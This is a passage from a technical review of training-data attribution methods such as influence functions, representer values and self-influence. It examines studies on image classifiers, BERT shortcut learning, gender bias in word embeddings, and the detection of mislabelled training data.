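Each of these scores produces a ranked list that a person has to interpret. A researcher picks a test example, often one that the model got wrong, scores the training set against it and looks at the few examples at each end of the ranking. If the helpful examples have something in common, the researcher infers that the model relied on it. The harmful ones suggest what the model confuses with the right answer. The early papers seldom tested these inferences, and Pruthi and colleagues say their own collection of such cases is "not meant to be an evaluation".

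### One fish, two classifiers

Koh and Liang used the procedure to show that two models can reach the same correct answer in different ways. Their training set was 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet. One model was Inception v3, a large pretrained image network. They retrained only its top layer, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression to the network's features. The other was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares photographs pixel by pixel and treats two as similar only if the distance between them is small. They then chose a fish photograph that both models classified correctly and scored the 1,800 training images for each model, using the smoothed hinge loss for the support vector machine.

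For the support vector machine, a training image's influence fell as its pixel distance from the test image grew, and distant images had almost none. Nearby fish images mostly helped the prediction and nearby dog images mostly hurt it, so the model worked much like a nearest-neighbour search. This follows largely from the kernel, and Koh and Liang expected it. For Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance. Koh and Liang concluded from the two most helpful images for each model that Inception had picked up the distinctive characteristics of clownfish, while the support vector machine had matched images superficially.

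With Inception, images of either animal could help or harm, and some of the most helpful were dogs that looked very different from the fish by the model's measure. The formula for logistic regression explains how a dog can help. Giving a dog image more weight makes "dog" more probable for that dog's own image. If $x_{\text{test}}^T H^{-1} x$ is negative, the same parameter change makes "fish" more probable for the test image. The harmful training image in the earlier two-pixel model becomes helpful in this way if its label is $-1$ instead of $+1$. Representer values on the same features would not have identified the helpful dogs, because they leave out the inverse Hessian and so treat every dog as evidence against "fish".

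The interpretation of the clownfish example rests on very few pictures and leaves out most of the data used to train the network. Inception had learned its features from ImageNet before Koh and Liang fitted the top layer, and they scored only the 1,800 images used for that last step. The ranking therefore omits most of the photographs from which the network learned to detect a clownfish's stripes. The scores can show which of the 1,800 images made use of such features, but not which photographs the network learned them from.

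Koh and Liang had firmer evidence that a few training images could decide this network's predictions. The network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they used the formula for altered examples to make an invisible change to one training image, retraining the top layer after each small adjustment. Altering one image flipped 335 of the 591 predictions (57%), altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Retraining confirmed the effect of altering images, but it did not test what Koh and Liang had inferred about clownfish.

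### Four children among 20,000 patients

In the second case, Koh and Liang introduced the fault themselves, so the right answer was known. They trained a logistic regression on data from 20,000 diabetic patients at more than 100 American hospitals to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data had 127 features, such as age, sex and length of stay. Of the 24 children under ten, 3 had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, which raised the children's return rate in the data from 12.5% to 75%. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

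The usual way to look for such a fault is to read the coefficients. The coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 other features had larger ones. Koh and Liang had balanced the dataset between patients who returned and patients who did not, so an otherwise average group with a 75% return rate would have a coefficient of only about 1.1, the natural logarithm of three-to-one odds. A coefficient also doesn't show how many patients it is based on, so one based on four patients can look the same as one based on thousands.

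Koh and Liang picked a random child whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly and scored each training patient's influence on that prediction. The four children in the training set ranked highest, each with 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patient. The one who had not returned was strongly helpful, and the other three were strongly harmful. They stood out because the other 19,996 patients all have a zero for the child feature and so don't constrain its coefficient. The loss is nearly flat in that direction, so the inverse Hessian magnifies the score of any patient who can shift the model that way. The formula for altered examples also identified the child feature as a major contributor to these scores.

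This demonstration is convincing, but the case was easy because four records held all the information about a feature that the test child shared. A fault spread across thousands of patients would not stand out as clearly, and Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as the patients of one hospital. A table of readmission rates by age would also have exposed the problem, but only to someone who already suspected age, whereas the influence scores did not require anyone to guess the feature.

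The ranking also could not list the actual fault, the 20 missing children. If an analyst took the word "harmful" literally and deleted the three children who had returned, the only child left would be one who had not, and the model would be biased in the opposite direction. The right fix is to find more records of children.

### Antelopes, digits and a microphone

Yeh and colleagues examined a network they had tuned to over 90% accuracy on Animals with Attributes, a set of animal photographs. For a picture of three grizzly bears, representer values and influence functions gave similar results: the positive examples were bears that looked like those in the picture, and the negative ones were similar-looking animals from other classes. For a rhino, Yeh and colleagues could not make sense of the images that influence functions selected, whereas the negative representer examples included elephants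 and zebras that resembled it. They counted this in favour of their own method, representer values. But a picture can be influential without resembling the test image, as the helpful dogs were, and judging a list by how sensible it looks would count such pictures as failures.

Yeh and colleagues drew their most ambitious inference from the network's errors on antelopes. The network misclassified 15 of the 181 antelopes in the test set, labelling 12 of them as deer. The same four training photographs were among the most inhibitory examples for all 12. Each showed antelopes but was labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that these labels had made the network less likely to predict "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside a larger animal. They suggested training with several labels per photograph, or removing the confusing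 ones.

This is plausible, but the scores do not establish it. Photographs labelled "zebra" or "elephant" might explain why "antelope" scored low, but not why "deer" scored highest. The four photographs might also rank highly for almost any antelope, because a representer value is a similarity multiplied by a weight that depends only on the training image. If they also rank highest for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly, they do not explain the errors. Yeh and colleagues also used the version of their method that fits a new last layer to the old network's probabilities, so the labels they blamed did not enter the calculation directly. A better test would be to correct the four labels, retrain the network and count how many antelopes it still misclassifies as deer.

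Yeh and colleagues also tried to show which part of a training image mattered. A logit is a sum with one term per training example, so its gradient with respect to the test pixels is also a sum. A saliency map of the test image therefore splits into one map for each training example, which gives the viewer more information than a list of influential images. For a test photograph of a zebra, the full map concentrated on the face. The map for a training photograph with a clear view of a zebra's face was the most concentrated there, and the maps for other training photographs spread further into the background.

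Pruthi and colleagues compared TracIn with both older methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 by looking at the images each method selected. On the digits, TracIn and representer points consistently found proponents that looked like the test image, but only TracIn reliably found opponents that looked like it. For a correctly classified cat from CIFAR-10, all three methods selected mostly cats as proponents and dogs as opponents, and TracIn seemed more consistent about the types of cat and dog.

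They also applied TracIn to the last layer of a network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and showed three proponents and three opponents for each of five test images. Most proponents had the same label as the test image. The opponents suggested what the network might confuse with the test image: castles for a church, French bulldogs for a Boston bull, loupes and spotlights for a wheel. For a chameleon, the opponents included a related lizard, the agama, but also broccoli and jackfruit. Green colour or bumpy texture might be responsible, but the list cannot separate the two, so Sindlinger and colleagues' warning about features that appear together applies here.

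The fifth image showed a microphone that the network had classified as a band-aid. Its top proponents were microphones of a different style, so Pruthi and colleagues suggested that more training photographs of the unusual style might fix the error, though they did not report trying this.

Tables of numbers are harder to read than images, but the same procedure works if the rows mean something to the reader. Pruthi and colleagues trained a small network to predict Californian house prices and looked at the proponents for Palo Alto, an expensive city near San Francisco. These proponents play a role similar to the recent sales an estate agent uses to price a house. They came from elsewhere in the Bay Area and from Sacramento, San Francisco and Los Angeles. One was on Santa Catalina, an island that also has expensive housing. The model had apparently used distant places with similar characteristics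 as well as neighbouring ones.

### The same outliers on many lists

Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from the ImageNet lists before presenting the lists, as they had for text. Influence functions also give such examples high scores for many unrelated test images, so a person who asks about ten predictions may see mostly the same few odd photographs each time.

These outliers can affect predictions in practice, not just in the influence estimates. In Koh and Liang's dog and fish data, the training image that the model was least sure about contained both animals. The model gave its label a probability of 77%, compared with 90% for the next least certain image. Koh and Liang altered this image, again invisibly, and flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test pictures of Koh's own dog. The image therefore belongs on all of those lists if they are supposed to show what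 could change a prediction, but it does little to explain why the model gave any particular answer.

Barshan and colleagues (2020), in *RelatIF*, proposed to look for examples with a large effect on the test prediction relative to their effect on the model as a whole. Write $g$ for the gradient of the training example's loss and $g_{\text{test}}$ for that of the test example. Their two scores rank training examples by

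$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^T H^{-1} g}{\lVert H^{-1} g \rVert} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{g_{\text{test}}^T H^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^T H^{-1} g}}.$$

The numerator is the ordinary influence score without the constant $1/n$. The first denominator measures how far the example moves the parameters. The second denominator estimates how much the example typically changes the model's losses, assuming the model's probabilities fit the data well. It equals the square root of the example's self-influence, again without the constant.

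Suppose a logistic regression gives one training image's label a probability of 0.1, perhaps because the label is wrong, and another's a probability of 0.99. Their misfit factors are 0.9 and 0.01. Let $x_{\text{test}}^T H^{-1} x$ be 0.1 for the first image, which has little to do with the test image, and 0.9 for the second, which is closely related to it. For simplicity, let $x^T H^{-1} x$ be 1 for both. The ordinary ranking puts the badly fitted image first, with a score of 0.09 against 0.009. The second formula divides each score by its misfit factor, which puts the related image first, with a score of 0.9 against 0.1.

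In logistic regression, the misfit factor cancels completely in both formulas. This removes the recurring outliers, but it also removes part of what made the score an estimate of the leave-one-out effect. Images can then look influential when they are not, as in the comparison of 1s and 7s. The closely related image in the example ranks first, even though deleting it would hardly change the prediction.

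A reader deciding which records to check or delete needs the ordinary ranking, and Barshan and colleagues agree that outliers are useful for debugging. The normalised ranking is usually better for seeing what a prediction has in common with the training data. But it is closer to a similarity search, so a reader should not assume that its top examples caused the prediction.

Normalising does not reduce the noise between training runs. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) argues that an influence score depends on the state a model reached in training, so researchers should average it over many likely states. The averaged scores agreed much better across methods. The clownfish and antelope examples each came from one trained network, and another run might have ranked different images as most influential.

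### Whether the examples help people

An accurate list of influential examples may not help the person reading it. In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues tested influence functions with people. Participants saw predictions of which water pipes would fail, made by two neural networks, one 90% accurate and the other 55%, using records of 9,062 pipes. For each prediction, they could see the ten training pipes with the highest influence, the ten with the lowest, or both. A chart showed each pipe as a line across its features, such as age, length and past failures, with thicker lines for more influential pipes.

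Showing users pipes from the training data increased their trust in the predictions only when the pipes had high influence and the model was accurate. *Effects of influence on user trust in predictive decision making* (2019) reports the same result in almost the same words, so it adds little independent confirmation. The examples did not raise trust in the poor model, which is encouraging, but the trust ratings did not measure whether users understood the predictions.

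Zhou and colleagues describe the ten lowest pipes as the least similar to the test pipe. If their ranking kept the sign of the scores, this description is wrong, because the bottom of a signed ranking contains the most harmful examples. These may be very similar to the test pipe but have the opposite outcome. The irrelevant pipes would be in the middle, where scores are close to zero.

Other studies also showed people examples but chose them by different methods, so they are only indirect evidence about influence scores. In an experiment with 165 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that example-based explanations made a digit classifier's mistakes seem more correct. Someone who sees a badly written 4 beside several similar 9s may well think "9" was a fair answer. The explanations affected only judgements of individual mistakes and did not make up for a bad model overall. People trusted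 classifiers with error rates of 30% to 60% significantly less than one with an error rate of 3%.

A more demanding test is whether examples help people predict what a model will do. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) selected the examples most likely to lead a learner to the model's own judgement of an image. The 66 participants who got a full explanation predicted the model's judgements better than the 76 who got no explanation. But the full explanation also included saliency maps, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. In a follow-up study, people only slightly preferred the selected examples to random ones, though the preference was stronger when the image categories were unfamiliar.

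*ProtoTEx* (2022) reports a weaker result for a text classifier that makes decisions by comparing inputs with learned prototypes. Participants saw five training examples and had to predict the model's decision. They were right 50% of the time with the examples the model had relied on and 43.3% with random ones, while guessing would give 40%. But they couldn't make a prediction in 8% of cases with the model's examples and 23.3% with random ones. When they did make one, they were right about 54% of the time with the model's examples and 56% with random ones. The model's examples seem to have made people more willing to answer, but not more accurate.

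In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked what people would want from explanations that trace predictions to training data. They criticised the field for concentrating on faster approximations to the leave-one-out effect without finding out whether anyone needed it. They interviewed ten people working with machine learning in areas such as health care and recruitment, then surveyed 31 model developers. They found that the most likely users were developers debugging a model, rather than people affected by its predictions. These developers wanted stable explanations that let them follow up their own suspicions about the data. They also generally preferred to see the effect of a group of training examples, whereas the early methods mostly presented a few examples with a separate score for each.

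## Reading the influential examples behind text predictions

Before 2020, most explanations of text classifiers highlighted words. This works well for sentiment analysis, in which a model labels reviews as positive or negative. A reader who sees "dull" highlighted in a film review can guess why the model labelled it negative. But some labels depend on how words relate to each other, which highlighting single words can't show. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) therefore tried to explain such predictions through training examples, mainly for natural language inference.

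### When shared words mislead

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second. If it does, the correct label is "entailment". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) pairs the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that only checks for shared words answers "entailment". This is wrong because, in the premise, the judge paid the actor.

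If the actor and the judge swap places in the premise, the same check gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The two premises contain the same words, so a reader who saw "actor", "paid" and "judge" highlighted could not tell whether the model's answer depended on the meaning of either premise.

McCoy and colleagues found a likely source of this shortcut in MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 pairs. Among the pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are labeled "entailment" and 261 are not. The 261 exceptions may not do much to discourage a model from learning the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so the model could learn to treat negation as a special case. Researchers use the term "dataset artifact" for an accidental pattern like this, which predicts the label but has no bearing on the task.

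To find out whether models had learned the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but half do not follow from it. They tested BERT, a pretrained language model that developers adapt to a task with further training. BERT labelled 84% of ordinary MNLI test pairs correctly. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", its accuracy was 0%.

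### Influence scores for BERT

Han and colleagues adapted BERT to both tasks, training only the last four of its twelve layers and the output layer. For sentiment, they trained on 10,000 sentences, reached 89.6% accuracy and explained 50 predictions. For inference, they trained on 10,000 pairs from MNLI, reached 84.6% accuracy and explained 30 predictions on HANS, one for each type of pair it contains. Even with these small training sets, scoring the examples for one prediction took about ten minutes.

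They measured the loss against the model's own answer, so a positive score marks a training example that supported that answer, right or wrong.

The influence formula assumes a convex loss, which BERT does not have, so the researchers checked the scores by retraining. For each prediction, they removed a tenth of the training set, retrained from five random seeds, and recorded the average change in the model's confidence in its original answer.

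| 1,000 training examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | −6.00% (±1.12) | −11.62% (±2.09) |
| Most opposing | +0.17% (±0.50) | +2.01% (±1.44) |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30% (±0.54) | +1.01% (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67% (±0.54) | +0.13% (±1.07) |

Removing the supporting examples clearly lowered the model's confidence. The result for opposing examples is weaker, especially on the inference task, where removing examples with scores near zero also raised confidence and the ranges for the two groups overlap.

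This experiment changed the training data itself, but it tested blocks of 1,000 examples, whereas a reader looks at the top five or ten. It also lacked an important control, which was to remove 1,000 random examples with the predicted label. In the one inference case that Han and colleagues print in full, all the supporting examples have the label that the model predicted and all the opposing ones have the other label. If this is typical, removing the top 1,000 also makes the predicted label rarer in the training set, which could by itself lower the model's confidence. The control would have separated this effect from the influence of the particular examples removed.

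### Comparing examples with highlighted words

Han and colleagues then compared influence scores with a standard method for highlighting words, which multiplies each word's vector by the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector and reverses the sign. Words with positive scores support the prediction, and words with negative scores count against it.

If the two methods agree, training examples that contain a strongly supporting word should have higher influence. Among training examples with the predicted label, this was true for sentiment, but the reverse was true for inference. Han and colleagues also deleted one word from the test input, recomputed the influence scores and counted how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed the same.

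| Word deleted from the test input | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the prediction | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Strongest evidence against it | 75.6% | 33.0% |

They expected the largest change after deleting the most supportive word, since this should lower the model's confidence in its answer the most. This happened in the sentiment task but not in the inference task, and they concluded that the methods are consistent for the first but can give very different explanations for the second.

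In both tasks, deleting a word with a strong score in either direction changed the list more than deleting a word with a median score, so highlighting found words that mattered to the influence ranking. The methods disagreed only about which direction mattered more. The comparison can't show which method is right about inference, because neither is known to be correct.

### What the influential pairs had in common

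For one HANS pair, the inference model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". One of the training pairs that most supported this prediction repeats "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis, and another pairs "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Neither involves managers or the passive voice. The supporting and opposing pairs all share many words between premise and hypothesis, so Han and colleagues suspected that the model had found the right answer through the shortcut of relying on word overlap.

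To measure this pattern over the whole training set, they compared each pair's influence score $s_i$ with its overlap rate, the extent to which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{overlap}_i \approx a + b\,s_i + c\,s_i^2.$$

A positive $c$ means overlap is higher at both ends of the ranking than in the middle. The scores are in standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.0033 adds about a third to the expected overlap rate of a pair ten standard deviations from the average.

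On HANS, the overlap coefficient averaged 0.00328 when the model predicted "entailment" and 0.00330 when it predicted "non-entailment". For 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, it averaged 0.00065, about a fifth as large. Han and colleagues also added a negation to the hypotheses of HANS pairs labelled "entailment", so that "saw" became "did not see". The overlap coefficient fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while a similar negation coefficient rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They concluded that the model responds to overlap whichever label it predicts, relies on it less in ordinary text, and balances it against negation when both are present.

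These conclusions rest on patterns in the ranked examples, not on retraining the model. The coefficient is nearly the same whether or not the model gave the answer that the shortcut predicts, so it can't identify the predictions the shortcut caused. The coefficient may also reflect only resemblance, since every HANS pair has complete overlap and similar training pairs could rank highly whatever rule the model had learned. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding an artifact in the top examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

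McCoy and colleagues had better evidence that the training data contributed to the problem, though they did not use influence scores. They added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to MNLI and retrained BERT, which then did very well on HANS without losing accuracy on ordinary pairs. In another version of the added data, they left out passive premises that entail their hypotheses, such as "The judge was paid by the actor", but kept those that do not. BERT then misclassified every example of the omitted type, probably because it had learned from the added pairs that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

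### Highlighting words inside the training examples

Han and colleagues already knew to look for lexical overlap, but a person who doesn't know what to look for has to compare whole training examples, which may be several paragraphs long. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) tried to make this easier by highlighting the important words in the influential examples. One version of their method takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training example's features, the same gradient Koh and Liang had used to alter training images. Another fits a small logistic regression that separates the most influential examples from the least influential ones by the words they contain.

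Pezeshkpour and colleagues first tried to rediscover known artifacts with BERT classifiers. Some film reviews on IMDB include a numerical rating, which gives away the label. Changing ratings to their opposites, such as 1 to 9, flipped 34% of the predictions on 100 test reviews, so the model used them. They then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words that each method returned. For inference, they counted how often the top word appeared in both sentences of a retrieved training pair.

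| Method | Rating found | Shared word found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradients on the test input | 64% | – |
| Integrated gradients on the test input | 78% | – |
| RelatIF examples, all words equal | 0% | 32.0% |
| RelatIF and gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| RelatIF and integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| RelatIF and logistic regression | 48% | – |
| Nearest neighbours and gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
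| Nearest neighbours and integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Nearest neighbours and logistic regression | 99% | – |

Integrated gradients average the gradient over a path from a blank input to the real one. Combining the methods can work very well, but only three of the six combinations beat integrated gradients alone at finding ratings. Someone looking for an unknown artifact wouldn't know which combination to choose. For inference, the nearest neighbours did much better than the influence scores. This is partly due to the test, since neighbours of a pair with complete overlap are likely to have high overlap themselves.

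Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for unreported artifacts. In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, they read the influential examples behind the model's mistakes and found nothing unusual. They then highlighted individual words in those examples, which brought up "@", "!", "you", "is", "white" and "trash". Masking "white" in the test tweets flipped 33.3% of the predictions and masking "you" flipped 13.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

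Just reading the top examples for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, suggested that questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" were often influenced by training questions of the same form. Rewording them as "Is X and Y the same?" changed 10% of the answers, even though the meaning hadn't changed. Asking whether X is different from Y should reverse every answer, but it reversed only 23%.

Both checks changed the test inputs but not the training data. They show that the model responds to these words and phrasings in ways it shouldn't, but not that it learned to do so from the examples at the top of the lists.

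Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the methods in a small user study. They planted artifacts in the training reviews, for instance by inserting certain neutral adjectives only into positive ones. Nine graduate students each worked on three artifacts, using a different method for each. The students found 3.7% of the artifacts with influential examples alone, 31.6% with words highlighted in the test review, and 47.0% with words highlighted in the influential examples. Most of those who had only the examples gave up early. The planted artifacts were single words in long reviews, which favours highlighting, so the study does not show that plain examples would work as poorly for a pattern such as lexical overlap.

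All of these methods also need test examples on which the artifact causes trouble. The students saw only reviews that the model had misclassified, and the IMDB test used only reviews with ratings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach.

### Training again on the helpful examples

Guo and colleagues' faster search made repeated scoring practical, and they used the helpful examples to correct a model's errors. They took 100 lexical-overlap pairs from HANS that a BERT model trained on MNLI got wrong, and scored the 1,000 nearest training examples for each pair. Only about 5% of the scores were helpful, but these were on average 25 times as large as the harmful ones. This suggested that a little more training on the helpful examples might do more good than removing harmful ones.

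The procedure begins with ten validation examples, called anchors, from the kind of data the model does badly on. It finds training examples that help with the anchors, takes one gradient step on ten of them, and repeats this ten times with new anchors. A gradient step on an example roughly imitates retraining with more weight on it. An exact imitation would multiply the gradient by the inverse Hessian, but Guo and colleagues used an ordinary learning rate instead to save computation.

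Average accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.8%. Part of this gain came from information in the anchors, which were themselves HANS pairs, so Guo and colleagues also trained directly on the anchors. Training on the helpful examples raised accuracy by about 2.5% more than training on the anchors did. It also worked better than training on random examples, while training on harmful examples made the model worse.

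However, accuracy did not improve on the part of HANS that tests lexical overlap in general, where the hypothesis can put the premise's words in a new order. The loss fell there, but too few probabilities moved far enough to change the model's answers. The gains came from the parts in which the hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

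Guo and colleagues also chose helpful examples from data that the model had not seen. Training on new pairs from HANS raised accuracy on HANS by more than 5.9%, about 2.8% more than training on the anchors did. Training on pairs from ANLI, a different inference dataset, raised accuracy on ANLI by more than 2.7%, about 1.7% more than the anchors did. On Amazon reviews that differed from the training reviews, neither the helpful examples nor the anchors made much difference, which suggests that the anchors did not represent the test reviews well.

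This is an intervention on the model, and it supports using the scores to choose what to train on next. It is weaker evidence of why the original model made its mistakes, since an example can help correct an error without having helped cause it. For instance, the new pairs from HANS and ANLI cannot have influenced the original model, which was not trained on them.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether influential examples explain predictions. They trained a second model to imitate the first, then gave it extra training on one influential example. Helpful examples improved the imitation on test pairs the first model had got right, and harmful examples improved it on pairs the first model had got wrong. This is close to what the definition of influence implies, because an example that makes the correct answer less likely will tend to push a near copy of the model towards the same wrong answer.

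### Tracing gender bias to newspaper articles

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, used influence scores to explain a property of a whole model instead of a single prediction. In a word embedding, words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Embeddings also pick up stereotypes from text, such as by placing scientific words nearer to male words than to female ones. Brunet and colleagues wanted to know which documents caused this bias.

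They measured the bias with an existing test based on four lists of eight words: scientific, artistic, male and female. For any word $c$, let $g(c)$ be its average cosine similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words. The bias is then

$$B = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{science}}\, g - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{arts}}\, g}{\text{standard deviation of } g \text{ over both lists}}.$$

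A positive value means that the scientific words lean further towards the male words than the artistic ones do.

Brunet and colleagues used GloVe, an embedding method that learns from a table of how often words occur near each other. Each row of the table acts as one training example, and removing an article lowers the counts in many rows, so the formula for altering training examples applies. With 200 numbers per word, an embedding of *New York Times* articles had about 86 million parameters, too many to score every article even with the recursive solver. They therefore treated everything except the main word vectors as fixed. Each word's vector then depends only on its own row, and the Hessian splits into blocks of 200 by 200, one per word. The bias depends on only 32 words, so only those words' blocks are needed.

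They tested the scores by removing articles from two collections and retraining. The collections were Simple English Wikipedia, with about 29,000 articles, and 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They also used a second measure of bias, which compared musical instruments with weapons. For each combination of collection and measure, they removed ten sets of articles, five predicted to raise the bias and five to lower it, and trained five new embeddings without each set. The $r^2$ between predicted and actual biases was at least 0.985. Including sets with opposite predicted effects makes a high correlation easier to get, but the predictions also ranked the sets correctly by the size of the effect. The predictions underestimated the change when it was large enough to reverse the bias.

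Of the 40 chosen sets, 38 changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets. On Wikipedia, removing the ten articles with the highest scores for gender bias lowered it by 40%. Removing ten articles chosen by a simpler method based on word counts lowered it by only 4%. The chosen articles also affected bias in word2vec, another embedding method. Removing 10,000 *New York Times* articles, less than 1% of the collection, reduced word2vec's gender bias from 1.35 to 0.11.

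This is the strongest evidence from the four studies that used influence scores, because Brunet and colleagues changed the training data and measured the outcome that the scores predicted. They tested only sets of articles, because the effect of removing one typical article is near zero and cannot be distinguished from the variation between training runs.

The researchers' observations about individual articles come from reading the 50 most influential ones. Most of the articles' effects on the bias made sense. Those that reduced it included "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" and interviews with female doctors and scientists, and those that increased it included obituaries of male astronomers. A few effects seemed to have the wrong sign, such as that of an events guide that increased the bias even though it mentioned a women's science group. Some articles contained words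 related to the scientific or artistic words on the lists but none of the listed words themselves, so a search for those words would have missed them.

Reading the top articles also revealed a weakness in the bias measure. Many of them were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words on their lists. Because rare words occur so seldom, a few articles can change their vectors a lot. Removing 0.07% of the *New York Times* articles reversed the measured bias, but the reversal may reflect shifts in a few rare words more than a general loss of stereotypes. Brunet and colleagues found a similar shift with a different measure of gender bias, but they used the same word lists.

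## Finding wrong class labels by self-influence

Checking every label in a set of 50,000 photographs by hand to find the wrong ones takes too long. Koh and Liang proposed ranking the training examples by self-influence, the influence score of an example on its own loss, and having a person check the labels from the top of the list. The ranking doesn't require a prediction to explain, a test set or trusted labels.

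### Why a wrong label stands out

Suppose somebody has labelled a photograph of a dog "cat". *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses such a case to explain the idea. A model trained without this photograph would probably call it a dog, based on the other dogs in the training set, so its loss on the label "cat" would be high. If the photograph is included, the model can adjust its parameters to answer "cat" for this image, and the loss falls. The example therefore has a large leave-one-out effect on itself. A correctly labelled photograph of a dog usually has a small one, because the model can learn the right answer from the other dogs.

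So a mislabelled example is very helpful to itself, even if it harms many other predictions. The influence formula gives its self-influence when the training example also takes the place of the test example:

$$\text{score}(z, z) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z, \hat{\theta})^T H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat{\theta}).$$

If the Hessian is positive definite, this is never negative. Zhu and Cangelosi keep Koh and Liang's minus sign in their formula but describe ranking the scores in descending order, which, taken literally, would put the least suspicious examples first.

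For logistic regression, the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\sigma(-y\theta^T x)^2 \; x^T H^{-1} x.$$

The first factor is the squared probability that the model assigns to the other label. The loss depends only on that probability, so self-influence and loss partly measure the same thing. Self-influence also depends on the second factor, which is large when the input is unusual and the other training examples do little to constrain the model's prediction for it. This factor matters most among badly fitted examples. If the model gives the other label a probability of 0.9 for one example and 0.99 for another, their losses are 2.3 and 4.6, but the squared probabilities are 0.81 and 0.98, so the second factor largely determines which example has the higher self-influence.

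The five-point regression gives a numerical example of the difference. For least squares, self-influence is twice the squared residual times the leverage. The table omits the factor of 2 because it is the same for every case.

| Case | Loss (squared residual) | Leverage | Loss × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3.24 | 0.6 | 1.94 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (3, 6) | 3.24 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| (4, 8) | 12.96 | 0.3 | 3.89 |
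| (5, 1) | 12.96 | 0.6 | 7.78 |

If (5, 1) is a faulty reading, ranking by loss cannot separate it from the correct point (4, 8). Ranking by self-influence puts the faulty point first, with a score of 7.78 against 3.89, because the faulty point has higher leverage.

Leverage can also make a faulty point harder to find. Suppose the faulty reading is (3, 1) instead, and the last point is (5, 10). The fitted line is then $\hat{y} = -1 + 2x$. The faulty point has 16 times the loss of any other point, but only about five times the self-influence of the two end points, because leverage is lowest in the middle of the range. Self-influence improves on loss when the errors fall on unusual inputs, where a model can adjust to fit them, but loss may already be the clearer signal when they fall on ordinary inputs.

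### The inspection test

Researchers rarely know which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so they usually test a ranking by planting errors:

1. They take a dataset whose labels they trust and change a known share of the training labels.
2. They train a model on the altered data.
3. They score every training example and sort the examples by score.
4. They check the labels in that order and restore the ones they changed. A computer can do this, since it has the original labels.
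5. After each further share of the dataset, they record how many of the errors they have found. They may also retrain the model on the partly corrected data and measure its test accuracy.

The fifth step gives an inspection curve, which plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of the training set checked. Checking in random order gives a straight diagonal on average, since the first 20% of the examples contain about 20% of the errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect ranking puts all of them in the first 10% of the examples checked.

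The curve does not directly show what share of the checked labels were correct. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and checking the first fifth of the data finds 80% of them, three in five of the checked labels were correct. The test-accuracy curve can show a difference between two rankings that find equally many errors, if one of them finds the more damaging errors first.

### Spam, automobiles and horses

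Koh and Liang ran this test on spam filtering, where the labels come from users and an attacker may tamper with them. They used the Enron1 dataset, with 4,147 emails for training and 1,035 for testing. The model was a logistic regression on the words in each email. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails and repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips each time. They compared checking the emails in order of self-influence with checking them in order of training loss and in random order.

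Ranking emails by self-influence worked better than ranking them by loss or checking them in random order, and it let Koh and Liang repair the dataset without checking too many emails. They showed the comparison only as curves and did not report how much better self-influence did than loss. The setting suits the method, since the influence formula is most reliable for logistic regression and a dataset of a few thousand examples is small enough to solve a separate linear system for each one.

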